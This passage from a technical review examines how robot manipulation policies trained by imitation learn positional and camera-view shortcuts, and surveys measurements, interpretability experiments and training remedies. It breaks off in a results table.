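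However, a visible difference was not enough. In these early experiments, which used only the Object suite, success after a swap never exceeded 12%, even for the versions that did well on the standard tasks. The large gain on Object swaps appeared only in the main experiments, which trained one policy on all four suites.

### Moved objects on a real arm

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real UR5e robot arm, again with π0.5 and imitation learning. The arm had to pick up one of four objects, such as a coffee can or a purple cube, and put it in a box. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard policy had 100 per object, all in one layout. The other policies had 25 per object in each of four layouts: the original and versions of it mirrored front to back, left to right, and both ways. Front-back mirroring did not ruin the training here, which suggests that the earlier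 problem depended on how the scenes looked to the camera.

The researchers then moved the objects and the box to positions that none of the policies had seen in training. The standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the policy trained on four layouts without pairing in 30, and the full method in 35. At the original positions, the standard policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the other two in 37 each.

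Adding demonstrations without changing the layout made little difference. A standard policy succeeded in 1 of 50 trials with objects at new positions, including ten trials with a can it had never seen. When trained on four times as many demonstrations, it succeeded in 3.

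## How robot datasets tie camera view, place and task together

When Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm on four times as many demonstrations without changing the layout, it still usually failed after the objects were moved. Large robot datasets have a similar weakness because they combine many smaller datasets that different teams recorded separately, each showing a few tasks in a few places from a few camera positions. A policy can therefore infer what to do and where to reach from the camera view alone.

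Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They measured existing datasets, derived a formula for how closely view and task are linked, and ran experiments on policies trained by imitation.

### A million episodes in separate parts

Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of more than a million robot episodes, which developers have used to train OpenVLA, π0 and other policies. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of the datasets in it. To measure the variety within one of these parts, they took the first image of each episode and used networks already trained on images to turn it into a list of numbers. If $x$ and $y$ are the lists for two images drawn at random from the same part, its variety is

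$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]},$$

where $t$ sets how similar two images must be to count as alike. The value is close to 1 if nearly all the images look the same.

By this measure, every part was much less varied than ordinary image datasets. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for more variety, was several orders of magnitude less varied than they were. Changing the room or camera position for every episode is difficult, and most parts contain fewer than ten tasks.

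The parts also have little in common. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one part, and only 3.7% of the pairs of parts shared any task. When Xing and colleagues plotted the images by similarity, the parts formed separate clusters, whereas ordinary image datasets overlapped.

Policies trained on this collection sometimes do a task from one part of it when told to do a task from another. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, and the Coke can task is found only in another.

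### How much the view gives away

Xing and colleagues use mutual information to measure how closely the view and the task are linked. Let $u$ be the task, including the position of the object, and $v$ the camera view. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the amount by which knowing the view reduces uncertainty about the task. They divide it by the average entropy of the two:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

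The result is 0 if the view and the task are unrelated, and 1 if each completely determines the other.

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large parts that share no tasks or views, and that view and task are independent within each part. Knowing the view then identifies the part but gives no further information about the task. Identifying one of two equally likely parts takes one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$.

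The uncertainty about the task is one bit for the choice of part, plus the average uncertainty within the parts:

$$H(u)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big],$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the tasks in the first and second part. The same holds for the view. Write $C$ for the total of all four entropies inside the parts: $H(u_1)+H(v_1)$ for the first part and $H(u_2)+H(v_2)$ for the second. Then

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

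If each part has one view and one task, nothing varies within a part, so $C=0$ and the measure is 1. If each part has two equally likely views and two equally likely tasks, each of the four entropies is one bit, so $C=4$ and the measure is 0.5. With four of each, $C=8$ and the measure is one third.

The mutual information between the view and the task is one bit in all three cases. With four tasks per part, the view still rules out half of the eight tasks, but a policy needs the instruction to choose among the other four. With more tasks per part, the view is less sufficient for identifying the task, though the two remain correlated.

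The formula does not include the number of demonstrations, and *PerturBot* (2026) likewise notes that adding more demonstrations of the same kind leaves such cues predictive.

Xing and colleagues consider the independence assumption approximately valid because teams record each dataset under controlled conditions, but they also found exceptions. In one dataset, people changed the background over time, and these changes coincided with new tasks. In another, the scene and the task changed together. Such a dataset behaves like several smaller datasets, each with even less variety. A third dataset also had distinct clusters, but they came from occasional lighting changes unrelated to the task.

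They also give an upper bound on the measure for parts that share some tasks or views, which falls to zero when the parts share all of them. As stated, the bound fails if the shared tasks or views are common in one part and rare in the other. Suppose both parts contain the same two views and two tasks. The first view and the first task each appear 90% of the time in the first part and 10% of the time in the second, independently of each other within each part. The bound is then 0, but the measure is about 0.32. Overlap removes the link completely only if the shared views or tasks are about equally common in both parts.

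### Wider views and closer views

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO's Spatial suite, in which the robot picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate. The ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts. The researchers removed a second bowl from the scene, so a policy that followed the camera view to the wrong starting place would reach for an empty spot.

Xing and colleagues built each training set from two parts, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions. For the test, they filmed the bowl positions of one part from the camera angles of the other. People watched every run and scored it 1 if the policy clearly attempted the task paired with that camera view in training, 0.5 if its aim was unclear, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, whether or not it succeeded. They call the average score the degree of shortcut learning.

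They trained three policies by imitation: Diffusion Policy, which sees images but receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters; and π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of angles within each part or moving the two ranges closer together reduced the shortcut for all three. As the data improved, the policies went from always failing the swapped test to sometimes succeeding. They usually stopped following the view before they could do the right task.

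Using more bowl positions in each part also helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy had trouble identifying the relevant parts of the image without an instruction.

The formula does not fully explain why wider ranges of views help. If each part has one task and two views, $C$ is 2 and the measure falls from 1 to 0.67, but the view still completely determines the task. The wider ranges may have helped because their edges were closer together, or because the policy practised finding the bowl from more angles. The results also don't show how much variety an ordinary dataset needs, because the researchers chose the angles for each policy to find the point where its behaviour changed.

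More camera views can make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA on ten tasks, first with one view for each part of the dataset and then with a different view for each task. Success in the swapped test fell to zero when the number of views rose from two to ten. The measure is 0.46 when each part has one view and five equally common tasks, because the view narrows the choice only to five tasks. It is 1 when each task has its own view, because the view then identifies the task.

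Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the same shortcut in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a VLA by imitation on one group of LIBERO tasks seen from the left and another seen from the right. When they swapped the views, the VLA never completed the instructed task, and its degree of shortcut learning was 0.73. On a real robot, they trained a policy with each target colour paired with one viewpoint, then swapped the pairings. The policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and did the task associated with the viewpoint in 47.2%.

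### A third object seen from both sides

Xing and colleagues also tested π0 on a real robot arm with two cameras. They trained it by imitation on 20 left-camera demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate and 20 right-camera demonstrations of putting a snack bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration, so the arm was supposed to use the instruction to choose between them. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the policy's success rate was 0.2 and its degree of shortcut learning was 0.6.

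The researchers then added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, filmed by both cameras. These demonstrations linked the two parts of the dataset. The success rate in the swapped test rose to 0.75, and the observed shortcut disappeared.

The new demonstrations did not show the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left, so for those two objects the camera view still determined the task. A policy could fit all the data by picking up the paper when the instruction mentioned it and otherwise following the camera view. Unlike a distinguishing level in a game, the new data did not directly penalize the original shortcut.

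The bridge probably worked because the policy now had to use the instruction. From the left, the arm sometimes had to pick up the tissue bag and sometimes the paper, so the policy could not tell which from the view alone. Once it had learned to make this choice from the instruction, it could choose between the two bags the same way. If each of the four combinations of task and view is equally common, the bridge lowers the mutual-information measure from 1 to 0.4.

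In another experiment, Xing and colleagues added synthetic images instead of new demonstrations. They used a model called ZeroNVS to redraw every image as if the other camera had taken it. This raised success in the swapped test to 0.55 and lowered the degree of shortcut learning to 0.15.

If the synthetic views were as good as real ones, each task would appear equally often from both cameras and the measure would be 0. The synthetic views should therefore have worked better than the bridge, but worked less well. Imperfections in the images could explain this, although with ten trials per condition, the difference between 0.55 and 0.75 could also be due to chance. The bridge also gave the policy practice on a third task.

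Xing and colleagues also broke the link between objects and scenes by editing the images. In one dataset, the left camera showed the arm picking up a banana against a yellow tablecloth. In the other, the right camera showed it picking up a watermelon with no tablecloth. A program cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted a different object in the same place, so the recorded movement still led to an object. It then put the original object elsewhere in the scene as a distractor.

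This reduced π0's degree of shortcut learning from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator. In the simulator, the researchers checked only whether the policy followed the shortcut, not whether it completed the task, because their editing method was too simple for precise results.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* reports that too large a share of synthetic images in the training data can dilute what the policy learns from real demonstrations and make training unstable.

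### Policies that never receive an instruction

Another way to measure how much a scene reveals about the task is to train a policy without instructions and test it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LangForce* with a VLA trained by imitation. The table compares its success rates (%) with those of the same kind of policy trained with instructions. RoboCasa is a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

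| Tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

On RoboCasa, the instructions added only about three percentage points to the success rate. The Spatial result is more striking because the standard scenes contain two bowls and the instruction specifies which one to pick up. The policy still succeeded 90.2% of the time without the instruction because each arrangement of objects went with one task, so the layout was a positional cue that could replace the instruction almost entirely.

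The Goal suite's ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that cannot tell which task it should do would pick the right one about 10% of the time by chance, close to the 9.8% that Lian and colleagues measured. A dataset can therefore make instructions necessary by using the same scene for several tasks.

These results show that a policy could manage without instructions in most of the tests, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues suggest that ordinary VLAs often ignore instructions, but another of their experiments complicates this. They trained policies on two real-robot datasets with more variety and tested them in a simulator that looked quite different. The policy without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, and the standard policy 55.2%. The standard policy had evidently learned something from the instructions that helped it in the new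 setting.

The policy with instructions also had a lower training error, at 0.08 compared with 0.13 for the policy without them. The second error is more than 50% higher than the first, though Lian and colleagues call the two comparable. In these datasets, the task was apparently harder to infer from the scene than in most of LIBERO.

### Which cue a policy follows

The mutual-information measure describes a dataset, not the policy trained on it. If several cues predict the task, it can show how predictive each one is, but not which one the policy will use.

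Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give an example in which a policy often followed the less predictive cue. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. If the book was on its own, the arm had to pull it out horizontally. If another book was stacked on top, it had to use a vertical pulling motion so that the other book would not fall. The researchers trained a policy by imitation on 120 demonstrations:

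| Situation | Background | Correct motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book on its own | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Whether another book is stacked on top predicts the motion perfectly, so the measure for that cue is 1. A white background goes with the horizontal motion only three quarters of the time, and the measure for background colour is about 0.48. But when Agia and colleagues tested the policy against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, and the other book fell. The policy succeeded in only 44% of trials.

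The background determines which movement the robot makes, much as the camera view does, although it is not a positional cue. It also fills far more of the image than a single book does, which may make it easier for a network to extract.

To find the cause of the failures, Agia and colleagues estimated how much each demonstration had helped or harmed the policy's chances of success. The most harmful ones showed horizontal pulling against a white background. They used these estimates to remove half the demonstrations, leaving a more balanced set, and the success rate then rose to 84%. Another method, which compared images from successful and failed runs, appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause instead, because the failures happened when one was present.

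Xing and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why policies rely on some cues more than others. Their linear model predicts the action $y$ from $u$ and $v$, with both weights starting at zero. The first training update to the weight on $v$ is proportional to the covariance between $v$ and $y$. If the views in the two parts were twice as far apart, this covariance would be about twice as large, so the model would learn the cue faster. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between parts than instructions do, which could explain why policies follow the images. But real policies are not linear, and the argument covers only the start of training.

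A cue's strength can matter even when its predictiveness stays the same. *When Listening Becomes Easier* describes a test on a real robot with policies trained by imitation to move a cup left or right. During training, purple cups always went left and green cups right. When the researchers broke this link, SmolVLA, a small VLA, never followed the colour, and a variant with an older vision-language model followed it in 17.5% of trials. After both were trained on data in which a blue towel in the background also went with the purple cup, the figures rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for the variant. Colour alone already predicted the task perfectly, so the measure was 1 with and without the towel.

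Policies can also differ when they learn from the same data. In a version of Xing and colleagues' two-view LIBERO test, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA followed the camera view in 99% to 100% of swapped episodes, but SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0, so a larger model is not necessarily less prone to the shortcut. Better general performance did not prevent the shortcut either, since the researchers tried several vision-language models inside SmolVLA and the one with the best average benchmark scores produced a policy that often followed the view.

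SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but still completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. This may be because a policy needs to account for where the camera is to turn an image into the right movement. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained by imitation often infer the camera's position from a fixed background, and that this inference fails when the camera or the workspace moves. A policy could therefore identify the right bowl but still reach for the wrong place.

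The controlled tests identify the shortcut because the researchers built it into the data. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine which cues are used by policies trained on all of Open X-Embodiment, where many features of a scene change together.

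## What researchers found inside robot policies

When a robot arm reaches for where an object used to be, its policy may have failed to locate the moved object, or it may have located the object and still sent the arm to the old position. The movement looks the same either way, so researchers have examined the networks to tell which happened. All the policies they studied learned by imitation.

### The scene's usual task or the object's usual place

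After a swap in LIBERO's Object suite, either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction could cause the arm to go to the requested object's old place. To separate these two influences, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose five scenes where that object was not in the spot it had occupied in its own training demonstrations.

The table shows where the gripper first closed. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates movements one symbol at a time, and TurboVLA is a small, fast VLA.

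| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly did what they had always done in that scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The three π policies responded to the new instruction but usually went to where the named object had been during training, which is an instruction shortcut. Both are positional shortcuts and produce the same error after a swap.

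Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, found that the image strongly influenced the policy in a simpler test. They trained a VLA on short movements in a stated direction, such as up or down, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the usual image, the predicted movement matched the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. With an image from the opposite movement, this fell to 35%, which is below chance. The policy still received the original arm position, so the image and position may have conflicted in a way that never happened in training.

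### Whether π0.5 locates the moved object

VLAs divide their input into tokens, such as a patch of the image or part of a word, and represent each one as a list of numbers. Each token takes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, which uses weights to set how much comes from each. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention weights from the tokens for an object's name to the image patches showing that object.

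Researchers started with PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying the robot policies π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. When they moved a wine bottle, attention from the bottle's name moved to its new position. The same happened in π0.5, where the share of attention on the new position rose from 0% to 30%, but not in π0 or π0-FAST.

Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the object's name in the instruction was 6.4 times as strong on the object as on an average part of the image. The ratio was only 1.3 when the instruction named another object, so visual prominence alone does not explain the stronger attention. In the four other policies the researchers measured, attention to the named object was only 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

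The policies differed in this way before they trained on LIBERO. The general-purpose version of π0.5 had this attention pattern, while the general-purpose versions of π0 and π0-FAST had lost it during their earlier robot training.

Attention alone does not show that π0.5 uses the object's position to move the arm. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that in several policies, changing the instruction changed the network's internal computation, but the arm often still went for the original object. This happened even though researchers could recover information about the new target from that computation.

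### Two routes from the instruction to the movement

Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of π0.5's attention to test whether the position matters. Information from the instruction can reach the action tokens, which represent the planned movement, by two routes. In the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. In the image route, the image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. The image route can therefore mark where the named object is.

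The researchers made two cuts. One stopped the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the other stopped the action tokens from attending to it. For each cut, they set the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and left the instruction and images unchanged. They also checked that the cuts worked. With the first cut in place, for example, reordering the words of the instruction no longer changed the image tokens.

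The researchers then ran π0.5 on five tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. In two of these tasks, the requested object was now where another object had been during training, so the arm could have found it by following a shortcut. The count of reaches to the moved object excludes those two tasks, but the total of 200 episodes includes them.

| Route cut | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Other first closes | Task completed |
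|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 52 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 88 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 75 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 110 | 8 |

Without the image route, π0.5 never reached the moved object by this count. Without the direct route, it reached the object more than twice as often as it did with both routes, and went to the old place about half as often. So the policy had been using the object's current position, but the direct route often overrode it. Task completions exceed reaches in the third row because the arm also found many of the objects in the two excluded tasks.

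In unchanged scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route cut. In a repeat with 250 episodes per condition, it reached the object 249 times with the direct route cut and 213 times with the image route cut. Either route is usually enough when the object is in its training place, so training on the demonstrations did little to favor one over the other.

Cutting attention can put a network into states that did not occur in training, and this disruption may itself cause errors. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which also blocks attention in VLAs, warns against treating such failures as natural ones. The fall from 29 reaches to 0 could be partly due to this disruption, because cutting the image route did not send the arm to the old place more often, and many of the lost reaches ended elsewhere. The rise from 29 to 64 is stronger evidence, because general damage to a network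 would not normally make it better at finding a moved object.

A narrower test helps explain the first result. When the researchers blocked the image tokens' access to the object's name alone, the number of reaches still fell to 0. Blocking the action tokens' access to the name alone made almost no difference, with 30 reaches instead of 29. The tendency to reach toward the old place may therefore come from the other instruction tokens, which can contain information from the name.

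Zhang and colleagues also gave the image tokens and action tokens different instructions. In the orange juice task, when the action tokens received the instruction for a second object, the arm went to that object's training position in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when they received the original instruction or none. In the alphabet soup task, giving the action tokens another instruction or none reduced gripper closures at the soup's old position from 29 to 9 of 50. The arm was not drawn to the second object's training position in this task, so the strength of the pull depends on the object.

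π0 responded differently to the cuts. It never reached the moved object with either route cut, by the same count. This fits the attention results, since its names did not single out the moved object in the image. Two policies can thus make the same mistake because one has not located the object and the other has located it but does not go there.

The routes only partly separate sight from memory. The instruction tokens also attend to the image, so the direct route may contain current information about the scene, and the image route may contain remembered places. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) supports this caution. It copied internal values between runs in three VLAs and found the target's location in text tokens and, for π0.5, also in image tokens. Those tests covered only the start of an episode, when the robot is always in the same state and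 both objects are visible.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues used the cuts to correct π0.5 without training it again. They adjusted the network's prediction at each of the ten flow-matching steps that produce a movement. Write $v$ for the normal prediction, $v_{-\text{image}}$ for the prediction with the image route cut and $v_{-\text{direct}}$ for the prediction with the direct route cut. The contributions of the routes are then

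$$v_g = v - v_{-\text{image}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{-\text{direct}}.$$

The method, pathway-separated guidance, replaces $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v + a v_g - b v_d.$$

The researchers set $a=5$ and $b=1$. Setting $b=1$ removes the direct contribution, so the formula becomes $\tilde v = v_{-\text{direct}} + 5v_g$. For this calculation, the image cut only stops the main camera's tokens from reading the names of things in the instruction. The correction changes the arm's motion but not the prediction for opening and closing the gripper.

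After swaps in the Object suite, π0.5 reached the requested object in 52.6% of episodes with guidance, up from 22.0%. Task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the standard LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each decision took about 50% longer.

The researchers had used some of the episodes to choose $a$ and $b$. In episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with these, the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. The improvement also remained when they counted only tasks in which the object had not moved to another object's training position.

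Each correction helped on its own. In a separate set of 200 episodes, the unmodified policy reached the object 42 times. Strengthening the image route raised this to 89, removing the direct contribution raised it to 75, and doing both raised it to 105. The improvement from strengthening the image route addresses part of the objection to the cuts, because blocking that route had the opposite effect.

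Strengthening the whole instruction did not work as well. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposed amplifying the difference between predictions made with and without the instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this method lowered the number of reaches to the moved alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The arm mostly picked up the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. If the instruction steers the arm toward both the object and the object's old place, amplifying all of it can make the error worse.

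Guidance works only if the network has located the object. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, because the name did not direct attention to the right object. π0 with guidance reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 episodes. *RHO* reports that π0.5 always succeeded with the barbecue sauce after a swap, so results for single objects can differ greatly between evaluations.

When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal suite by more than 30 cm, guidance raised the rate at which the arm reached them from 24% to 50%. Replacing $v_g$ with a push toward the object's true position raised that rate to 81%, but the arm completed only 18% of the tasks. So a better signal about where to go would not be enough, because the arm often could not finish the task that far from the object's usual position.

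All these experiments used LIBERO and one simulated robot arm, and only π0.5 and π0 underwent the cuts.

### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue that VLAs learn movement programs tied to absolute coordinates in the workspace. They studied five VLAs and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 episodes.

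The researchers' main method is activation injection. They recorded a network's activations while the robot did task A, then ran the robot on task B and overwrote the activations at each time step with those from task A. If the injected activations represented an idea such as "pick up the cup", the rest of the network might apply it to the cup's position in the new scene. If they represented a fixed path, the arm would follow the path from task A.

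The researchers measured whether the resulting actions were closer in direction to task A's actions or task B's, excluding near-ties. π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but 57.0% for GR00T-N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. With near-ties included, X-VLA's rate fell to 39.5%. Injection had no effect in ACT.

The π0.5 result is much weaker evidence than the 99.6% figure makes it seem. The policy's action module has 18 layers, and Grant and colleagues overwrote the outputs of the last two for every action token, which left very little computation afterward. They report that with the same initial noise, the replacement gives exactly the recorded action. The arm was therefore largely replaying a recording, and input from the new scene could not correct its movement. Replaying a recording of a policy that tracks objects perfectly would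 also send the arm to the old coordinates.

Grant and colleagues attribute the lower figure for SmolVLA to the way the model interleaves its language and movement layers. Their method may also have contributed, because they could overwrite only part of each layer's output in that network, so some of the live computation continued.

The researchers tested whether the injected activations redirected the arm merely because they were unusual. Injected activations in π0.5's second-to-last layer were 46.9 units from the average, compared with 18.0 for natural ones, by a measure that accounts for normal variation. Random activations of the same size were at least as far away, but they produced movements closer to task A in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance. The content of the recording therefore mattered, which is also what one would expect from a replay.

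When Grant and colleagues injected an equal mix of recorded and live activations, the arm followed the recorded task in 34 of 35 episodes. With a quarter of the recorded activations, it did so in 4 of 35. Recorded activations can therefore determine which task the arm follows without fully replacing the live ones, but this does not show what the policy does without the recording.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They removed one route within the policy and left the rest running, so the arm could still respond to the objects in front of it.

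### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues also trained π0.5 on seven tasks with a real UR10e robot arm, using 335 demonstrations. The model succeeded in 76.2% of ordinary trials. They then injected activations from one task into the model while giving it the instruction for another.

When researchers injected activations for a block-stacking task, the robot arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials instead of putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected activations for the toy task during block stacking, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never did the wrong task without injection, and it did so in one of 48 trials with random activations.

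The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. Its gripper closed on nothing, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. The researchers had also reused the recorded noise, so an exact replay of the recording would produce the same behavior.

In the more informative comparison, without injection, the policy received the instruction for the same task and reached for the displaced object. So on this arm, π0.5 could follow an object over the same distance that supposedly showed its movements were fixed. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' simulated tests, in which the arm usually followed a target that had moved 10 cm.

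Grant and colleagues also offer some evidence from π0.5 without injection. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the robot's hand ended up. But every task in the Object suite ends at the basket, so the hand's final position there is weak evidence of which object the arm went for. They found no effect in the Goal suite either, which is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the named object usually determined where π0.5 first closed its gripper.

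### Selecting a task without an instruction

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues changed the vision-language part of the network and let the movement module respond. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single fixed pattern to the activations at those words. They had calculated the pattern by comparing runs using the real instruction with runs using the filler.

In the Goal suite, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes with the filler alone, 113 with the added pattern, and 139 with the real instruction. It completed the task in 6 episodes with a random pattern of the same size and 2 with a pattern for another task, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the network.

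Similar edits worked in three of the other four VLAs. Like Chen and colleagues' replacement of internal states, this shows that the vision-language part helps select what the arm does. The researchers tested each pattern in the same scene it came from, so it is unclear whether the vision-language part specifies an object or a place.

### Sparse autoencoders

Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to search the activations for individual concepts. As *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero ones. A feature often corresponds to one concept that people can recognize.

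If $h$ is a list of activations, Grant and colleagues' version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b.$$

TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat h$ close to $h$. The researchers trained more than 520 of these autoencoders and found features for 79 concepts involving movements, objects and spatial relations.

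An accurate reconstruction could still leave out information the robot needed. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each. The autoencoders rebuilt the average of these tokens' activations with an error of at most 5%, but putting the rebuilt activations back into the policy cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. Rebuilding each token's activations separately kept the success rate at 81.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between the tokens, which distinguish approaching an object from handling it.

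Features that identified a task were not necessarily important for doing it. In π0.5, a single feature perfectly separated the tasks that involved opening something from those that did not, although there were only ten tasks. In the Object suite, removing features that matched a concept left success unchanged at 93%, but removing features that tracked the arm's motion lowered it by 14 percentage points. The network may store a concept in several features, so that removing one has little effect.

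Grant and colleagues point out that objects and their positions were correlated in training, so every feature the autoencoders learned reflects both. A feature that responds to the alphabet soup task might represent the soup or the part of the table where it always stood. The autoencoders therefore do not show whether movements are tied to coordinates.

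## Changes to training and input that weaken positional shortcuts

Moving the goal during training is the most direct remedy for a positional shortcut. In games, regret-based level selection does this by replaying the rare levels where the goal has moved. For robots, paired counterfactual demonstrations and bridge data add similar variation, while pathway-separated guidance corrects the policy after training. Researchers have also tried training robots with reinforcement learning after imitation learning, and changing what information a policy takes from the image.

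### Reinforcement learning after imitation

A policy trained by imitation learns only from the movements in its demonstrations. With reinforcement learning, it also learns from its own attempts, including those where the arm misses the object and has to try again.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation learning with reinforcement learning on OpenVLA, using a simulated arm that had to put an object on a plate. Both versions started from a model that had imitated 140 demonstrations. One then imitated 16,000 more, which a path-planning program had generated. The other trained with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate. In training, the object and the plate appeared at random positions within a rectangle on the table.

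To test unfamiliar positions, the researchers put the object and plate in a frame around that rectangle. They tested changes in appearance and wording separately. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Object and plate in unfamiliar positions | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
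| Object moves during the episode | 28.6 | 74.5 |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3 | 71.4 |

The policy trained with reinforcement learning already did better under the training conditions, so it is fairer to compare the share of its own success that each policy lost. In unfamiliar positions, the imitation policy lost 27% and the reinforcement learning policy lost 14%. With a reworded instruction, the losses were 14% and 5%. On an unfamiliar table, they were 8% and 10%, so reinforcement learning did not make the policy more robust to that change in appearance.

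The position result is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems. The imitation policy still grasped the object in 86.5% of the episodes with unfamiliar positions, compared with 92.2% under the training conditions, and about two thirds of its failures came after the grasp. A policy that moved the arm to a remembered position would have failed before grasping the object. Memorizing a position would have helped this policy little in training, because the object's position varied throughout.

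More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000, and the benefit levelled off at about 16,000. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the wider range of positions and hand orientations the arm passed through in training. The imitation policy often continued its movement after missing the object, whereas the reinforcement learning policy had learned to recover. The experiment covered one kind of task and was run only in simulation. All the demonstrations came from the planning program, which may produce less varied movements than people do.

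### A reproduction with a different starting point

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They summarize the original result as a success rate of about 0.75 with reinforcement learning and 0.55 with imitation, averaged over all the unfamiliar conditions. In their own runs, the figures were 0.77 and 0.62. Their imitation policy outperformed the original despite using only 2,000 demonstrations and an eighth as many training steps.

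They kept the main network fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights. This let them compare reinforcement learning from a fresh adapter with reinforcement learning from the adapter trained by imitation. In the table, "execution" combines the three tests: unfamiliar positions, unfamiliar arm poses and objects that move during the episode. All figures are success rates in per cent.

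| Training | Familiar conditions | Execution | Language and objects | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 |
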